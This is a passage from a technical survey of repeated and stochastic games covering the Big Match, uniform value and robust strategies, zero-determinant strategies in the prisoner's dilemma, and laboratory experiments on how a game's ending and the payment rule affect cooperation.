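The proof credits player 1 with 1/2 for each round before the game stops, and with the actual payoff of 1 or 0 afterwards. The stopping probability is chosen so that the expected credit cannot fall below M/(2(M + 1)), the limit of the guarantee in long games. If player 2 plays L, player 1 either stops and wins or continues as if M were smaller by one. If player 2 plays R, player 1 either stops and loses or continues as if M were larger by one. In both cases the expected gain and loss cancel exactly. The credit can exceed what player 1 earns before stopping by at most M/2 in total, because player 1 always stops by the time player 2 has played L on M more rounds than R.

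With M = 9, the guarantee is 0.405 for 100 rounds and approaches 0.45 in longer games. With M = 99 it approaches 0.495, but the formula guarantees nothing at 100 rounds and needs about 10,000 to reach 0.49. Player 1 does not have to know the length, but has to decide how long a game to prepare for. Inserting the bound into the mixture identity gives the corresponding guarantee for the discounted game,

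M/(2(M + 1)) − Mλ/2,

which is again 0.405 at M = 9 and λ = 1/100. The same strategy therefore secures at least 0.405 in the 100-round game and in the discounted game, while the optimal discounted rule secures 0.5 in one and 0.37 in the other.

This approach needs memory that can grow with the game, because d can become as large as the number of rounds played. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) examines how little memory is enough for near-optimal play in any stochastic game with long-run average payoffs, and points out that earlier strategies of this kind depend on hiding the contents of the player's memory from the opponent. History can matter even when player 2 must use the same probabilities in every round, as in the variant of the Big Match analysed in *Playing against a stationary opponent* (2025). In that variant, player 1 has a simple strategy that is nearly optimal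 for all small λ, but no strategy that depends only on the state and the round number achieves this.

#### The Mertens–Neyman theorem

Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved in 1981 that every zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and moves has a uniform value. Their strategy uses the optimal strategies of discounted games, but keeps changing the discount factor. After each round, player 1 compares the payoff just received with the discounted value of the new state. High payoffs raise a running score and low ones reduce it. The higher the score, the smaller the λ that player 1 uses in the next round. Player 1 therefore plays more patiently after doing well and gives more weight to immediate payoffs after doing badly. In the Big Match, player 1 is less likely to stop after player 2 has played many Rs and more likely to stop after many Ls, as in Blackwell and Ferguson's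 rule.

A player can therefore use the discounted strategies in a finite game of unknown length, provided that they adjust λ in response to the history of play. The strategy in the 100-round example fails because λ is fixed.

Khlopin (2018), in *One simple remark concerning the uniform value*, proves a Tauberian theorem for strategies. If the values converge uniformly over the starting states and a dynamic programming condition holds, then a single strategy that becomes optimal as λ goes to 0 also becomes optimal as the horizon grows, and conversely. The condition requires that the best achievable payoffs and the strategy's own payoffs can both be calculated, at least approximately, from the payoffs of an initial stretch and the value of what follows. The theorem does not apply to the rule of stopping with probability λ/(1 + λ), because that rule is a different strategy for every λ.

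The uniform guarantee covers payoffs counted from round 1. Ziliotto shows that in the Big Match it cannot extend to every later stretch of n rounds, however large n is. For any stretch known in advance, the value still tends to 1/2 as n grows, but no single strategy guarantees player 1 more than 0 over every such stretch. Suppose player 2 plays L with a small probability in each round. Sooner or later, a long run of Ls will occur by chance. Player 1 cannot tell whether player 2 is still randomizing or has switched to L for good. In the first case, stopping will probably bring 0 forever, and in the second, failing to stop brings 0 over the whole stretch.

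### When the discount factor is not known exactly

In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) looks for strategies that stay nearly optimal when the weights on future rounds are slightly wrong. The weights can follow any pattern in which they never increase and add up to 1, including finite averages, discounting and mixtures of discount factors. Neyman measures the distance between two patterns by the largest difference in the weight of any single round. By this measure, the equal weights of a 100-round game and the discounted weights at δ = 0.99 are 0.0063 apart, but the absolute differences add up to 0.73 over all rounds. That total is large enough for the same strategy to earn 0.5 under one pattern and 0.37 under the other.

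A game has robust optimal strategies if, for every tolerance ε, each player has a single strategy that is within ε of optimal for all patterns in any sufficiently small neighbourhood. The resulting payoffs must also vary by at most ε across the neighbourhood. Neyman proves that a zero-sum game has such strategies if and only if it has a uniform value, so every zero-sum game with finitely many states and moves has them. Small changes in the weights then change the value only slightly. Mertens and Neyman's theorem already gave each player one strategy that works whenever the players are very patient. Neyman's result also covers neighbourhoods where players are less patient, and shows that players can adjust their strategies gradually as the weights change.

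Exactly optimal strategies can change abruptly as the weights on the rounds change. In one of Neyman's examples, a single player chooses between 1 now followed by 0 for ever and 0 now followed by 1 for ever. The best choice switches when the weight of the first round passes 1/2. A player who accepts a small loss can shift gradually from one choice to the other by randomizing.

For any single known pattern of weights, a player in a finite zero-sum game has an optimal strategy that depends only on the state and the round. A strategy that must work for several patterns may also have to depend on the history, as in the Big Match. Neyman identifies classes of games in which the strategy need not depend on the history, including those where only one player has a choice in each state.

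For non-zero-sum games, Neyman proves that robust approximate equilibria exist if and only if some strategies form an approximate equilibrium, with nearly constant payoffs, at all sufficiently long horizons. Every finite two-player stochastic game meets this condition. It is an open problem whether all finite games with three or more players do.

The trigger strategies in the running prisoner's dilemma are a simple example. Defecting in any round adds 1 in that round and nothing later, so a player can gain at most w₁, the weight of the first round, by deviating. Both players get 2 under every pattern of weights. The strategies are therefore a robust ε-equilibrium for all patterns with w₁ ≤ ε, including the equal weights of any game of at least 1/ε rounds. But Neyman's test, like Radner's original measure, values every gain as of the start of the game, so the objection of Mailath and colleagues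 applies here too.

### Equilibria at every high discount factor

One could instead require exact optimality and drop the finite horizons. Blackwell proved in 1962 that in any decision problem with one player and finitely many states and moves, some plan is exactly optimal for all δ close enough to 1. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies this standard to repeated games by defining a Blackwell equilibrium as a set of strategies that is a subgame perfect equilibrium at every discount factor above some threshold, even if the players' discount factors differ. One motivation is that players may be too unsure how long their relationship will last to put a single number on the chance of another round.

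In the running dilemma, the trigger strategies qualify with a threshold of 1/3, and permanent defection also qualifies. Tit-for-tat does not, because it is subgame perfect only when δ is exactly 1/3.

Requiring exact optimality over a range of δ severely limits randomizing. A player who randomizes between two moves must be indifferent between them. The difference between their payoffs is a power series in δ, and it can equal zero throughout an interval only if every coefficient is zero. In particular, the two moves must yield the same payoff in the present round. Higher payoffs later therefore cannot offset a lower payoff now, because the amount needed would depend on δ. Similarly, the optimal stopping probability in the discounted Big Match, λ/(1 + λ), makes player 2 indifferent at only one value of λ.

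This can make punishments milder. Cavounidis and colleagues give an example in which player 2 could hold player 1 to a payoff of 1/2 by randomizing between two moves, one of which is always better for player 2. In a Blackwell equilibrium, player 2 is never willing to do this, so the harshest punishment leaves player 1 with 3/4. A folk theorem still holds with the minmax payoff adjusted in this way when players see each other's moves and the set of attainable payoffs has full dimension.

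Much less holds when players do not see each other's moves. If they see only a noisy public signal and have no public random device, then in almost all games they can randomize only by playing an equilibrium of the one-shot game. If each player instead sees a private signal, and the signals are independent given the moves, then both players always defect in every Blackwell equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma.

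#### Why a known last round is not covered

The trigger strategies are an exact equilibrium for every discount factor δ from 1/3 up to 1, but not for any finite number of rounds. Cavounidis and colleagues note that their constructions do not need a constant discount factor. However, a known end is equivalent to a discount factor that drops to zero, far below any threshold.

Even with a single player, a plan that is exactly optimal at all high discount factors may not be exactly optimal when the end is known. In another of Renault's examples, the best plan for every small λ alternates forever between two states and yields 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. In a finite game of T rounds, the player can gain one more unit by leaving this cycle three or four rounds before the end. The right time to leave depends on the length of the game, so no plan is exactly optimal at all large horizons. However, never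 leaving lowers the average payoff per round by only 1/T, so the endless plan is still uniformly good.

In a repeated game, the corresponding requirement would be a single set of strategies that is an exact subgame perfect equilibrium at every length from some T₀ on. Every round from T₀ on could then be the last, so the players would have to play a one-shot equilibrium in each, after every history. In the plain prisoner's dilemma, this rules out cooperation. In the enlarged dilemma, where mutual P is a second one-shot equilibrium, patient players could cooperate through round T₀ − 1 and defect from then on, threatening to play P for the rest of the game if anyone deviates. But T₀ is fixed, so the share of cooperative rounds would shrink as T grows.

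## Strategies that fix a relation between the two players' payoffs

In the running dilemma, no equilibrium includes cooperation when the last round is known. One player alone can still guarantee certain facts about the payoffs in a game of any length, whatever the opponent does. A tit-for-tat player, for example, never falls more than 4 points behind in total. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that tit-for-tat belongs to a much larger family, the zero-determinant strategies. These let a player force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs in the endless game. The relation may be equality, a fixed payoff for the opponent, or a very uneven division of the gains from cooperation.

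Zero-determinant strategies are memory-one strategies, in which a player's chance of cooperating depends only on the two moves of the previous round. Each strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The name comes from Press and Dyson's proof, in which a certain determinant equals zero. A later proof uses only addition and also gives the error in the payoff relation for a game of known length.

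### Following one player's chance of cooperating

Suppose Row uses a memory-one strategy and Column does anything at all. Let c(t) be the probability that Row cooperates in round t. For each outcome a of a round, let p(a) be the probability that Row cooperates next, and let h(a) be 1 if Row has just cooperated and 0 otherwise. The expected value of p(a) in round t is c(t + 1), and the expected value of h(a) is c(t). The expected value of p(a) − h(a) in round t is therefore c(t + 1) − c(t). Over T rounds, the intermediate terms cancel and the sum is

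c(T + 1) − c(1).

Here c(T + 1) is the probability that Row would cooperate in round T + 1, which is never played. Both terms lie between 0 and 1, so the average of p(a) − h(a) over T rounds is within 1/T of zero. In the infinitely repeated game without discounting, this average tends to zero.

Row can use this to constrain the payoffs by playing a zero-determinant strategy, which sets the probabilities so that p(a) − h(a) = φB(a) for every outcome a, where B is a linear expression in the two players' payoffs and φ is a constant. Over T rounds, the expected total of B is then (c(T + 1) − c(1))/φ, so its average per round is within 1/(φT) of zero. This bound doesn't depend on Column's strategy, so it holds even against opponents who have unlimited memory or know T.

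Hilbe, Traulsen and Sigmund (2015), in *Partners or rivals?*, carry out the same sum with discounting, giving δp(a) − h(a) in round t the weight (1 − δ)δ^(t−1). Everything cancels except the first-round term, −(1 − δ)c(1), because the weight on distant rounds shrinks to zero. Row knows c(1) and can adjust the other four probabilities to allow for it, which makes the relation exact.

Ueda (2026), in *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting*, proves the bound for every finite T and for games with any number of players and finitely many moves. Earlier proofs for undiscounted games assumed that the long-run frequencies of the outcomes converge, which they may not. In one of Ueda's examples, a tit-for-tat player meets an opponent who alternates between blocks of cooperation and defection, where each block ends at three times the round number at which the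 previous one ended. With the payoffs of the running example, both players' averages keep swinging between about 0.5 and 1.5, but their totals never differ by more than 4.

### Tit-for-tat when the last round is known

For tit-for-tat, p(a) − h(a) is −1 if only Row has cooperated, 1 if only Column has, and 0 otherwise. In the running dilemma, Row's payoff minus Column's is −4, 4 and 0 in the same cases. Since tit-for-tat starts by cooperating, Row's total minus Column's after T rounds is

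4(c(T + 1) − 1).

Row would copy Column's last move, so c(T + 1) is 1 if Column cooperates in round T and 0 if Column defects. Row therefore finishes either level or 4 points behind, which is 0.4 per round over ten rounds. To exploit Row a second time, Column must first cooperate while Row retaliates, which gives Row the 4 points back.

Suppose Column knows that round 10 is the last, cooperates nine times and then defects. Column gets 21 and Row gets 17. If Column defects in all ten rounds, Column gets 3 and Row gets −1. The gap is 4 in both cases, although both players earn far less in the second. The bound limits how far Row can fall behind but puts little constraint on how much Row earns.

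Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, show that a symmetric two-player game has this bound, where an opponent can beat a tit-for-tat player by at most the largest one-round payoff difference at every length, if and only if it is an exact potential game. In these games, the difference between the players' payoffs has the form f(x) − f(y), where x is the opponent's move and y is the tit-for-tat player's. Since y is always the previous x, the sum cancels as before. All symmetric games with two moves qualify, as does a duopoly with linear demand. Rock-paper-scissors does not, because an opponent who always plays the move that beats their own previous one wins every round after the first. Ueda (2021), in *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy*, shows that tit-for-tat is a zero-determinant strategy in exactly these games.

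The bound requires Row to copy the opponent in the same game. Ueda (2025), in *Unbeatable imitation of a friend*, considers a player who copies a friend in the same role in another group. In the prisoner's dilemma, the imitator's total payoff can fall behind the friend's without limit. If the imitator and the friend always cooperate, and the friend's opponent always cooperates but the imitator's always defects, the friend gets 2 in every round and the imitator gets −1. Copying a friend is safe only if the payoff from each move does not depend on what the opponents do.

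### Equalisers, extortion and generosity

Press and Dyson also describe equalisers and extortionate strategies. With an equaliser, Row can fix Column's average payoff at any value from 0 to 2 in the running dilemma, but cannot fix Row's own payoff in this way. An extortionate strategy gives Row a fixed multiple of what Column gains above the payoff of mutual defection. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin later added generous strategies, under which Row bears the larger part of any shortfall from the payoff of mutual cooperation.

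With the running payoffs, Row can enforce all these relations by reacting only to Column's last move.

| Row's strategy | Chance of cooperating in round 1 | After Column cooperates | After Column defects | Relation in the endless game | Expected totals after T rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 0 | Equal payoffs | Row is 4 behind if Column defects last, otherwise level |
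| Equaliser | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | Column averages 1 | Column gets T + 1/2 after defecting last, otherwise T − 1/2 |
| Extortionate | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | Row gets three times as much as Column | Row gets three times Column's total, plus 6 if Column cooperates last |
| Generous | 1 | 1 | 2/7 | Row falls short of 2 by twice as much as Column | Row's shortfall is twice Column's, plus 5 if Column defects last |

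The only uncertainty in the last column comes from Column's final move. For the equaliser, the resulting error is as small as possible. Row must choose its round-T move without knowing Column's, and Column gets 1 more by defecting whatever Row does. Column's expected total therefore differs by 1 between its two choices, so for any target, at least one of the two totals must be off by at least 1/2. Knowing T does not help Row, because there is no later round in which to react.

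The same argument shows which relations Row could enforce exactly in a game of known length. If Column cooperates in round T, Row's total rises by 3 and Column's falls by 1. A linear relation between the totals holds whether or not Column cooperates only if it fixes Row's total plus three times Column's. Row can enforce such a relation by always defecting, but that is little use to a player who wants to reward cooperation.

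### How patient the players must be

With discounting or random stopping, there is always a further round in which to respond, but it counts for less. The word "finitely" in the title of Ichinose and Masuda (2018), *Zero-determinant strategies in finitely repeated games*, refers to random stopping, so their thresholds do not concern a known last round. They find that equalisers exist if δ is at least the larger of

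(T − R)/(T − P) and (P − S)/(R − S).

Here R and P are the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, T is the lone defector's payoff (not the number of rounds), and S is the lone cooperator's payoff. Extortionate and generous strategies exist if δ is strictly above the same threshold.

In the running dilemma both fractions are 1/3, which is also the threshold for the trigger strategy in the endless game. An equaliser has to make Column indifferent between the two moves. Cooperating lowers Column's payoff by 1 now, and the most Row can do in return is cooperate with certainty in the next round instead of defecting with certainty, which adds 3δ. Column can therefore be indifferent only if 3δ is at least 1. With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0 common in this literature, the threshold is 1/2.

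Hilbe and colleagues prove that the set of enforceable relations grows with δ, but no strategy can enforce exactly equal payoffs when δ is below 1. If Column defects in round 1, Column gets 4 points ahead, and Row retaliates a round later, when the same 4 points are worth less. Tit-for-tat still limits the gap in average discounted payoffs to 4(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9 this is 0.4, which is also the limit on the gap in average payoffs in a game of exactly ten rounds.

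Ichinose and Masuda also calculate how close to equality an enforceable relation can be. In the running dilemma, an extortioner's gain must be at least

(3 − δ)/(3δ − 1)

times the opponent's, and a generous player's shortfall must be at least the same multiple of the opponent's. The multiple is 5 at δ = 0.5, about 1.24 at δ = 0.9 and 1.02 at δ = 0.99. Tit-for-tat enforces exactly this smallest multiple for generosity, and tit-for-tat with a defection in round 1 enforces it for extortion. Discounting thus turns the fair strategy into a slightly generous one if it begins with cooperation, and into a slightly extortionate one if it begins with defection.

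#### Larger groups

*Zero-Determinant strategies in repeated multiplayer social dilemmas with discounted payoffs* (Govaert and Cao, 2019) extends these thresholds to groups, where one player controls a relation between their own payoff and the average payoff of the others. If five players can each contribute 1 to a fund that is doubled and shared equally, an extortioner can hold the others' average payoff to a fraction s of the extortioner's own, provided s is at least 3/8.

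A player can enforce this lower limit at any δ by always defecting. Each contribution by another player brings the defector 0.4 but raises the others' average payoff by only 0.15. To enforce a relation closer to equality, the extortioner must reward contributions in later rounds, so δ must be high enough. The threshold is about 0.29 at s = 1/2, 0.71 at s = 3/4 and 0.89 at s = 0.9, and it reaches 1 at s = 1. The extortioner therefore cannot enforce equality with discounting, as in the two-player case.

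Group size and the game's payoffs both limit how much one player can extract. In a very large group with the same doubled fund, s cannot be below 1/2. In a group version of the snowdrift game, the players who clear a blocked road share the cost while everyone benefits. With five players and a benefit of twice the cost, extortionate strategies can enforce only fractions of 7/8 or more, while generous ones can enforce any fraction between 0 and 1.

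### The opponent's best reply

Press and Dyson also conclude that, in the endless game, extortion makes the two players' payoffs rise and fall together, so Column can maximize its own payoff only by maximizing Row's, which means cooperating in every round. *Adapting paths against zero-determinant strategies in repeated prisoner's dilemma games* (Miyagawa, Mamiya and Ichinose, 2022) proves a version with discounting, in which Column uses a memory-one strategy and keeps changing it in any way that raises Column's payoff. If Row's strategy links the payoffs positively and δ is above the threshold, Column ends up cooperating throughout. The proof requires a condition on the stage-game payoffs, which the running example meets.

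A known last round changes this conclusion but not the enforced relation. Against the extortioner in the table, cooperating lowers Column's payoff by 1 but raises Row's chance of cooperating in the next round by 0.6, which adds 1.8 to Column's expected payoff. Column should therefore cooperate in every round except the last, which has no next round. Over ten rounds, full cooperation gives Column an expected total of 6.2 and Row 24.6. If Column defects in round 10, Column gets 7.2 and Row gets 21.6, still exactly three times as much.

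The bound still holds when Column knows the length of the game, because it applies to every strategy Column could use, including those that depend on the number of rounds left. Column's best reply can change, however, because the last move has no consequences, which alters how Column's strategies compare. Press and Dyson also show that a longer memory gives Column no advantage when the game continues indefinitely. In the ten-round game, however, Column gains a point by counting the rounds, which a player who remembers only the previous round cannot do.

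The best reply can change much more if Row reacts slowly. *Evolutionary performance of zero-determinant strategies in multiplayer games* calls φ the convergence factor because it determines how fast the payoffs approach the enforced relation, without affecting the relation itself. The extortioner in the table has φ = 0.1. With φ = 0.01, Row enforces the same threefold relation in the endless game by cooperating with probability 0.96 after mutual cooperation, 0.9 after cooperating alone, 0.06 after defecting alone and 0 after mutual defection.

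Each time Column cooperates, this slower extortioner's probability of cooperating in the next round rises by only 0.06, and the effect then shrinks by a tenth each round. Column needs at least eight further rounds to regain the 1 point it gives up by cooperating, so its best reply is to defect in the last eight. In a ten-round game, Column's expected total is −3.7 if it always cooperates and about 0.13 if it cooperates twice and then defects. The guarantee is also much looser, since Row's total can exceed three times Column's by as much as 39 points. A result about extortion in an endless game therefore applies well to a finite game only if the finite game is long compared with the time Row takes to react.

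All these replies assume that Row keeps to the announced strategy. If Row were free to choose again, cooperation would unravel from the last round. It would also unravel in the five-player group. Govaert and Cao find that generous strategies can sustain full contribution in equilibrium if δ is at least about 0.71, but in a known last round each player would gain 0.6 by not contributing.

Press and Dyson recognize that commitment matters even without a last round. If Column believes that Row might change strategy, Column may be able to force Row to offer better terms by refusing to cooperate, and the game becomes bargaining over an ultimatum. In experiments that Hilbe and colleagues describe, people were reluctant to give in to extortionate computer programs, although full cooperation would have earned them the most. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*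 reports that programmed extortionate and generous strategies both enforced their payoff relations against human players. Extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long enough and the participants knew they were playing against a computer.

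## Laboratory games with fixed, random and discounted endings

Experiments can show whether the choice between a finite and an endless model matters as much in practice as in theory. In most, students play a prisoner's dilemma on computers for small amounts of money. Researchers cannot run an endless game, so a random draw usually decides after each round whether a pair continues.

### Random endings and fixed lengths

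Dal Bó compared random and fixed endings with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a four-sided die determined whether the game continued, with a probability of 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, pairs played exactly two or exactly four rounds, the expected lengths of the random games. Every session also included one-shot games. Participants played up to ten games under each rule, always with a new partner, and were matched so that their choices could not influence anyone they would meet later.

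The table gives the percentage of participants who cooperated in each of the first four rounds. It leaves out the first three games under each rule, when participants were still learning.

| Ending | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exactly one round | 10.3 | | | |
| Exactly two rounds | 13.3 | 6.9 | | |
| Continues with probability 1/2 | 30.9 | 26.1 | 19.9 | 12.5 |
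| Exactly four rounds | 34.6 | 21.6 | 19.0 | 10.6 |
| Continues with probability 3/4 | 46.2 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 34.6 |

In the last round of a game known to have four rounds, participants cooperated about as rarely as in a one-shot game. In round 4 of a game with a 3/4 chance of continuing, they cooperated more than three times as often. The gap already existed in round 1, when the expected total was four rounds for both groups, so participants were responding to the known end and not only to the expected length. They also generally did not overestimate the length of the random games, since 93% of participants in an additional experiment estimated it correctly or too low.

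Even so, about a third of participants cooperated at the start of the four-round game, where backward induction predicts that nobody will. With experience, cooperation over all four rounds fell from 32% in the first game to 21% in the tenth, while the random games showed no such decline.

Dal Bó also varied the payoffs. The trigger strategy can sustain cooperation if the continuation probability is at least 0.45 with the more favourable payoffs, or at least 0.54 with the less favourable ones. At a probability of 1/2, where it can do so only with the more favourable payoffs, both players cooperated in 19% of rounds with those payoffs and in 3% with the others. The less favourable payoffs allow a different equilibrium at 1/2, in which the players take turns defecting while the other cooperates. Participants alternated only slightly more often when this was an equilibrium.

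#### One long game without practice

People who play only one game respond much less to the type of ending. In *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, Normann and Wallace (2004) had 40 pairs of students in London play a single game of at least 22 rounds. They told one group the game would last exactly 22 rounds and another only that it would last at least that long. In two further groups, the game continued after round 22 with probability 1/6 in one and 5/6 in the other.

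Over the first 22 rounds, participants cooperated 42% of the time with the known end, 51% with the unknown end, 60% with the low continuation probability and 61% with the high one. None of these differences was statistically significant. The two random endings produced almost the same behaviour, although in theory cooperation should unravel at the low probability of 1/6, just as it does with a known end. With these payoffs, cooperation requires a continuation probability of at least 0.31. Cooperation dropped significantly only in the group with the known end, in rounds 20 to 22.

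However, the experiment had only ten pairs in each group, so it could easily have missed a substantial effect. The gap of 18 percentage points between the known end and the low continuation probability had a p-value of 0.19, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. In a later version, *The impact of the termination rule on cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma* (2011), Normann and Wallace suggest that people may have to play the whole game several times before backward induction affects them.

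Other experiments support that suggestion. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combine data on 2,415 participants from 15 studies. They estimate how first-round cooperation depends on the payoffs and the continuation probability, separately for each level of experience. Some of their estimates are for payoffs equivalent to those of the running dilemma.

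| Continuation probability | Cooperation in the first game | In the seventh game | In the fifteenth game |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

With these payoffs, the trigger strategy is an equilibrium only if the continuation probability is at least 1/3. In their first game, participants seem hardly to notice whether the probability is above or below this threshold, but by the fifteenth they cooperate four times as often at 0.895 as at 0.105. At 0.5, cooperation is an equilibrium, but only half of them choose it. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that high rates of cooperation require more than a cooperative equilibrium. Cooperating must also be worthwhile for a player who is quite unsure what the other will do.

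In an experiment reported in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) varied the number of players while keeping the minimum discount factor for cooperation constant. Cooperation still fell as groups grew.

People can also adjust quite quickly to a new continuation probability. When Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018) switched participants from a low to a high probability in *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, cooperation was high from the first game. Participants switched from high to low cooperated more than usual for a few games before learning to defect.

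### Four ways to represent an endless game

Random termination ties the length of a game to the discount factor. At δ = 0.75, a game lasts four rounds on average and more than seven only 13% of the time, which is inconvenient for studying long relationships. *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel 2016) compares random termination, the usual method, with three alternatives, all at δ = 0.75.

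- In random termination, payoffs keep their full value, and the game continues after each round with probability 0.75.
- In discounting followed by random termination, the players are certain to play four rounds, and the payoffs shrink by a quarter from one round to the next. From round 5 on, the payoffs stay at their round-4 level, but each further round takes place only with probability 0.75. Round 5 therefore has a weight of 0.75³ × 0.75 = 0.75⁴, as in the endless game.
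- In discounting followed by a coordination game, the players also begin with four discounted rounds. Each then makes one final choice between the trigger strategy and permanent defection, and receives the discounted total that these strategies would earn from round 5 on.
- In block random termination, a draw after each round decides whether the game has ended, but the players learn the results only after every fourth round. Their choices count up to the round in which the game ended, and the researchers ignore any later ones.

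The three methods with random draws have the same equilibria if the players care only about expected earnings. The coordination game also requires assuming that the trigger strategy and permanent defection represent everything the players might do from round 5 on.

192 students at New York University took part, each playing under one method. In the first twelve games, players each earned 40 if both cooperated and 20 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 48 and the cooperator 12. With these payoffs, steady cooperation is an equilibrium if δ is at least 0.29. The last six games reduced the reward for mutual cooperation to 24, which raised the threshold to 0.86, above the experiment's δ of 0.75.

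| Method | Round-1 cooperation, threshold 0.29 | Round-1 cooperation, threshold 0.86 | All rounds, threshold 0.29 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random termination | 75% | 20% | 65% |
| Discounting, then random termination | 53% | 25% | 47% |
| Block random termination | 61% | 18% | 41% |
| Discounting, then coordination game | 68% | 18% | 57% |

The figures for the coordination method leave out the final choice. Under every method, participants cooperated much less once steady cooperation was no longer an equilibrium. All four methods appear to work on this comparison alone.

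#### A threat that players did not use

Behaviour within each game shows that the coordination method fails to reproduce the incentives of an endless game. Cooperation fell rapidly over the four ordinary rounds, much as in a game with a known end. Most participants then chose the trigger strategy in the final choice, almost regardless of earlier play.

Fréchette and Yuksel used games 10 to 12 to measure how much cooperation in round 5 depended on the opponent's choice in round 1. With the method that used a coordination game, participants who had cooperated in round 1 were only 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate in round 5 if the opponent had also cooperated in round 1. With the other three methods, the difference was 62 points.

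The payoffs gave participants ample reason to make their final choice depend on earlier play. Each got 50.6 points if both chose the trigger strategy and 25.3 if both chose permanent defection. Both outcomes are equilibria, so players could have threatened a defector with a loss of 25.3 points, while defecting in round 4 gained only 3.4. The same kind of threat sustains cooperation in the enlarged dilemma, but the participants rarely carried it out.

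The players may have needed to agree on the threat first. Fréchette and Yuksel report that in experiments by David Cooper and Kai-Uwe Kühn, players who could exchange messages freely did use a final coordination game to punish defection, and told each other explicitly what would happen to a defector. Talking can also lead players to forgive a defection, but in these experiments it mainly made the threat clear. For finite folk theorems, this suggests that a second equilibrium is of little use unless the players already understand that it can be used to punish defection.

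#### Longer games with the same discount factor

For the three methods with random draws, Fréchette and Yuksel also estimated which strategies participants used. They compared each person's choices with those that 20 candidate strategies would prescribe, and looked for the mixture that best fitted the whole group.

| Estimated share of participants | Random termination | Discounting, then random termination | Block random termination |
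| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always defect | 14% | 26% | 25% |
| Trigger strategy | 32% | 10% | 21% |
| Tit-for-tat | 39% | 22% | 33% |
| Tit-for-tat, but defecting in round 1 | 2% | 18% | 5% |

Participants were less willing to start by cooperating under discounting followed by random termination, even though its expected length is seven rounds instead of four. Fréchette and Yuksel found this surprising, because researchers usually expect longer relationships to encourage cooperation. The estimates come from only about 50 participants per method, and the difference in the total share of strategies that begin with defection (18% against 46%) is significant only at the 10% level. Still, the results suggest that impatient players in a long relationship may behave differently from patient players whose relationship is likely to end soon, even when δ and the equilibria are the same.

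Cooperation was more stable within a game when discounting came first, partly because fewer participants used the unforgiving trigger strategy. It also depended less on how long earlier games had lasted. With block random termination, cooperation tended to recover slightly at the start of each new block, but this effect disappeared as participants gained experience. Fréchette and Yuksel recommend ordinary random termination unless a researcher specifically needs longer games.

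### Which rounds to pay for

Participants usually receive their money after the experiment, so the researcher must decide which rounds to pay for. Suppose a game continues with probability δ after each round and a participant earns xₜ in round t. If the researcher pays for every round, the expected payment is the discounted sum of earnings, by the earlier proof that random stopping is equivalent to discounting. If the researcher pays only for the last round, the expected payment is the average discounted payoff, because round t is the last with probability (1 − δ)δ^(t−1). Both rules preserve the incentives of the infinitely repeated game for participants who maximize expected earnings.

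Many researchers instead pay for one round drawn at random from those played. In a game of n rounds, each round has a 1/n chance of being the one that counts. The overall chance that round t counts is therefore

(1 − δ)(δ^(t−1)/t + δ^t/(t + 1) + δ^(t+1)/(t + 2) + …).

This gives extra weight to early rounds. Every game includes round 1, and in a short game it has a high chance of being the round that counts. The table shows the effect at δ = 0.75.

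| Round | Chance that it counts, if only the last round pays | Chance that it counts, if a random round pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 25% | 46% |
| 2 | 19% | 21% |
| 3 | 14% | 12% |
| 4 | 11% | 7% |

The last-round column gives the correct discounted weights. Sherstyuk, Tarui and Saijo (2012), in *Payment schemes in infinite-horizon experimental games*, predict that paying for a random round biases participants towards the present, and their experiments with repeated prisoner's dilemmas support this. Random-round payment makes participants maximize their average payoff per round, so the threshold for steady cooperation in the running example is again about 0.53 instead of 1/3.

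The distortion is larger when the game is likely to be long. At δ = 0.95, a constant payoff in all later rounds should be worth 19 times the same payoff in round 1, but with random-round payment it is worth only about 5.3 times as much. Chandrasekhar and Xandri (2022) show in *A note on payments in the lab for infinite horizon dynamic games* that the perceived value of the future in round 1 is at most half of what it should be. The bias weakens in later rounds, but players already take those rounds into account in round 1, so ignoring data from early rounds does not solve the problem.

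Paying for every round has a different weakness. A risk-averse participant who has already earned a lot may care less about further gains, and so may treat later rounds differently. If only the last round pays, there are no earlier winnings to consider. Chandrasekhar and Xandri prove that last-round payment is the only rule that preserves the players' preferences in every game of this kind, whatever their attitude to risk.

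Their example is a person deciding how much to save. Under the theory being tested, consumption should stay constant or grow. Paying for every round or for a random one can make it decline, and a researcher might then mistake this effect of the payment rule for gradual learning. The choice between paying for every round and paying for the last seems less important in the prisoner's dilemma, where Fréchette and Yuksel report that Sherstyuk and colleagues found no difference in behaviour between the two rules.

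### Money in a game that must end

Experiments with money test the effect of endings outside the prisoner's dilemma. People accept tokens that are useless in themselves because they expect others to accept them later. If everyone knows when trading will stop, nobody has a reason to accept tokens in the last period, and by backward induction nobody should accept them earlier. Reinhard Selten and colleagues argued in 1997 that random termination cannot reproduce an endless game in the laboratory, because participants know that the session must end.

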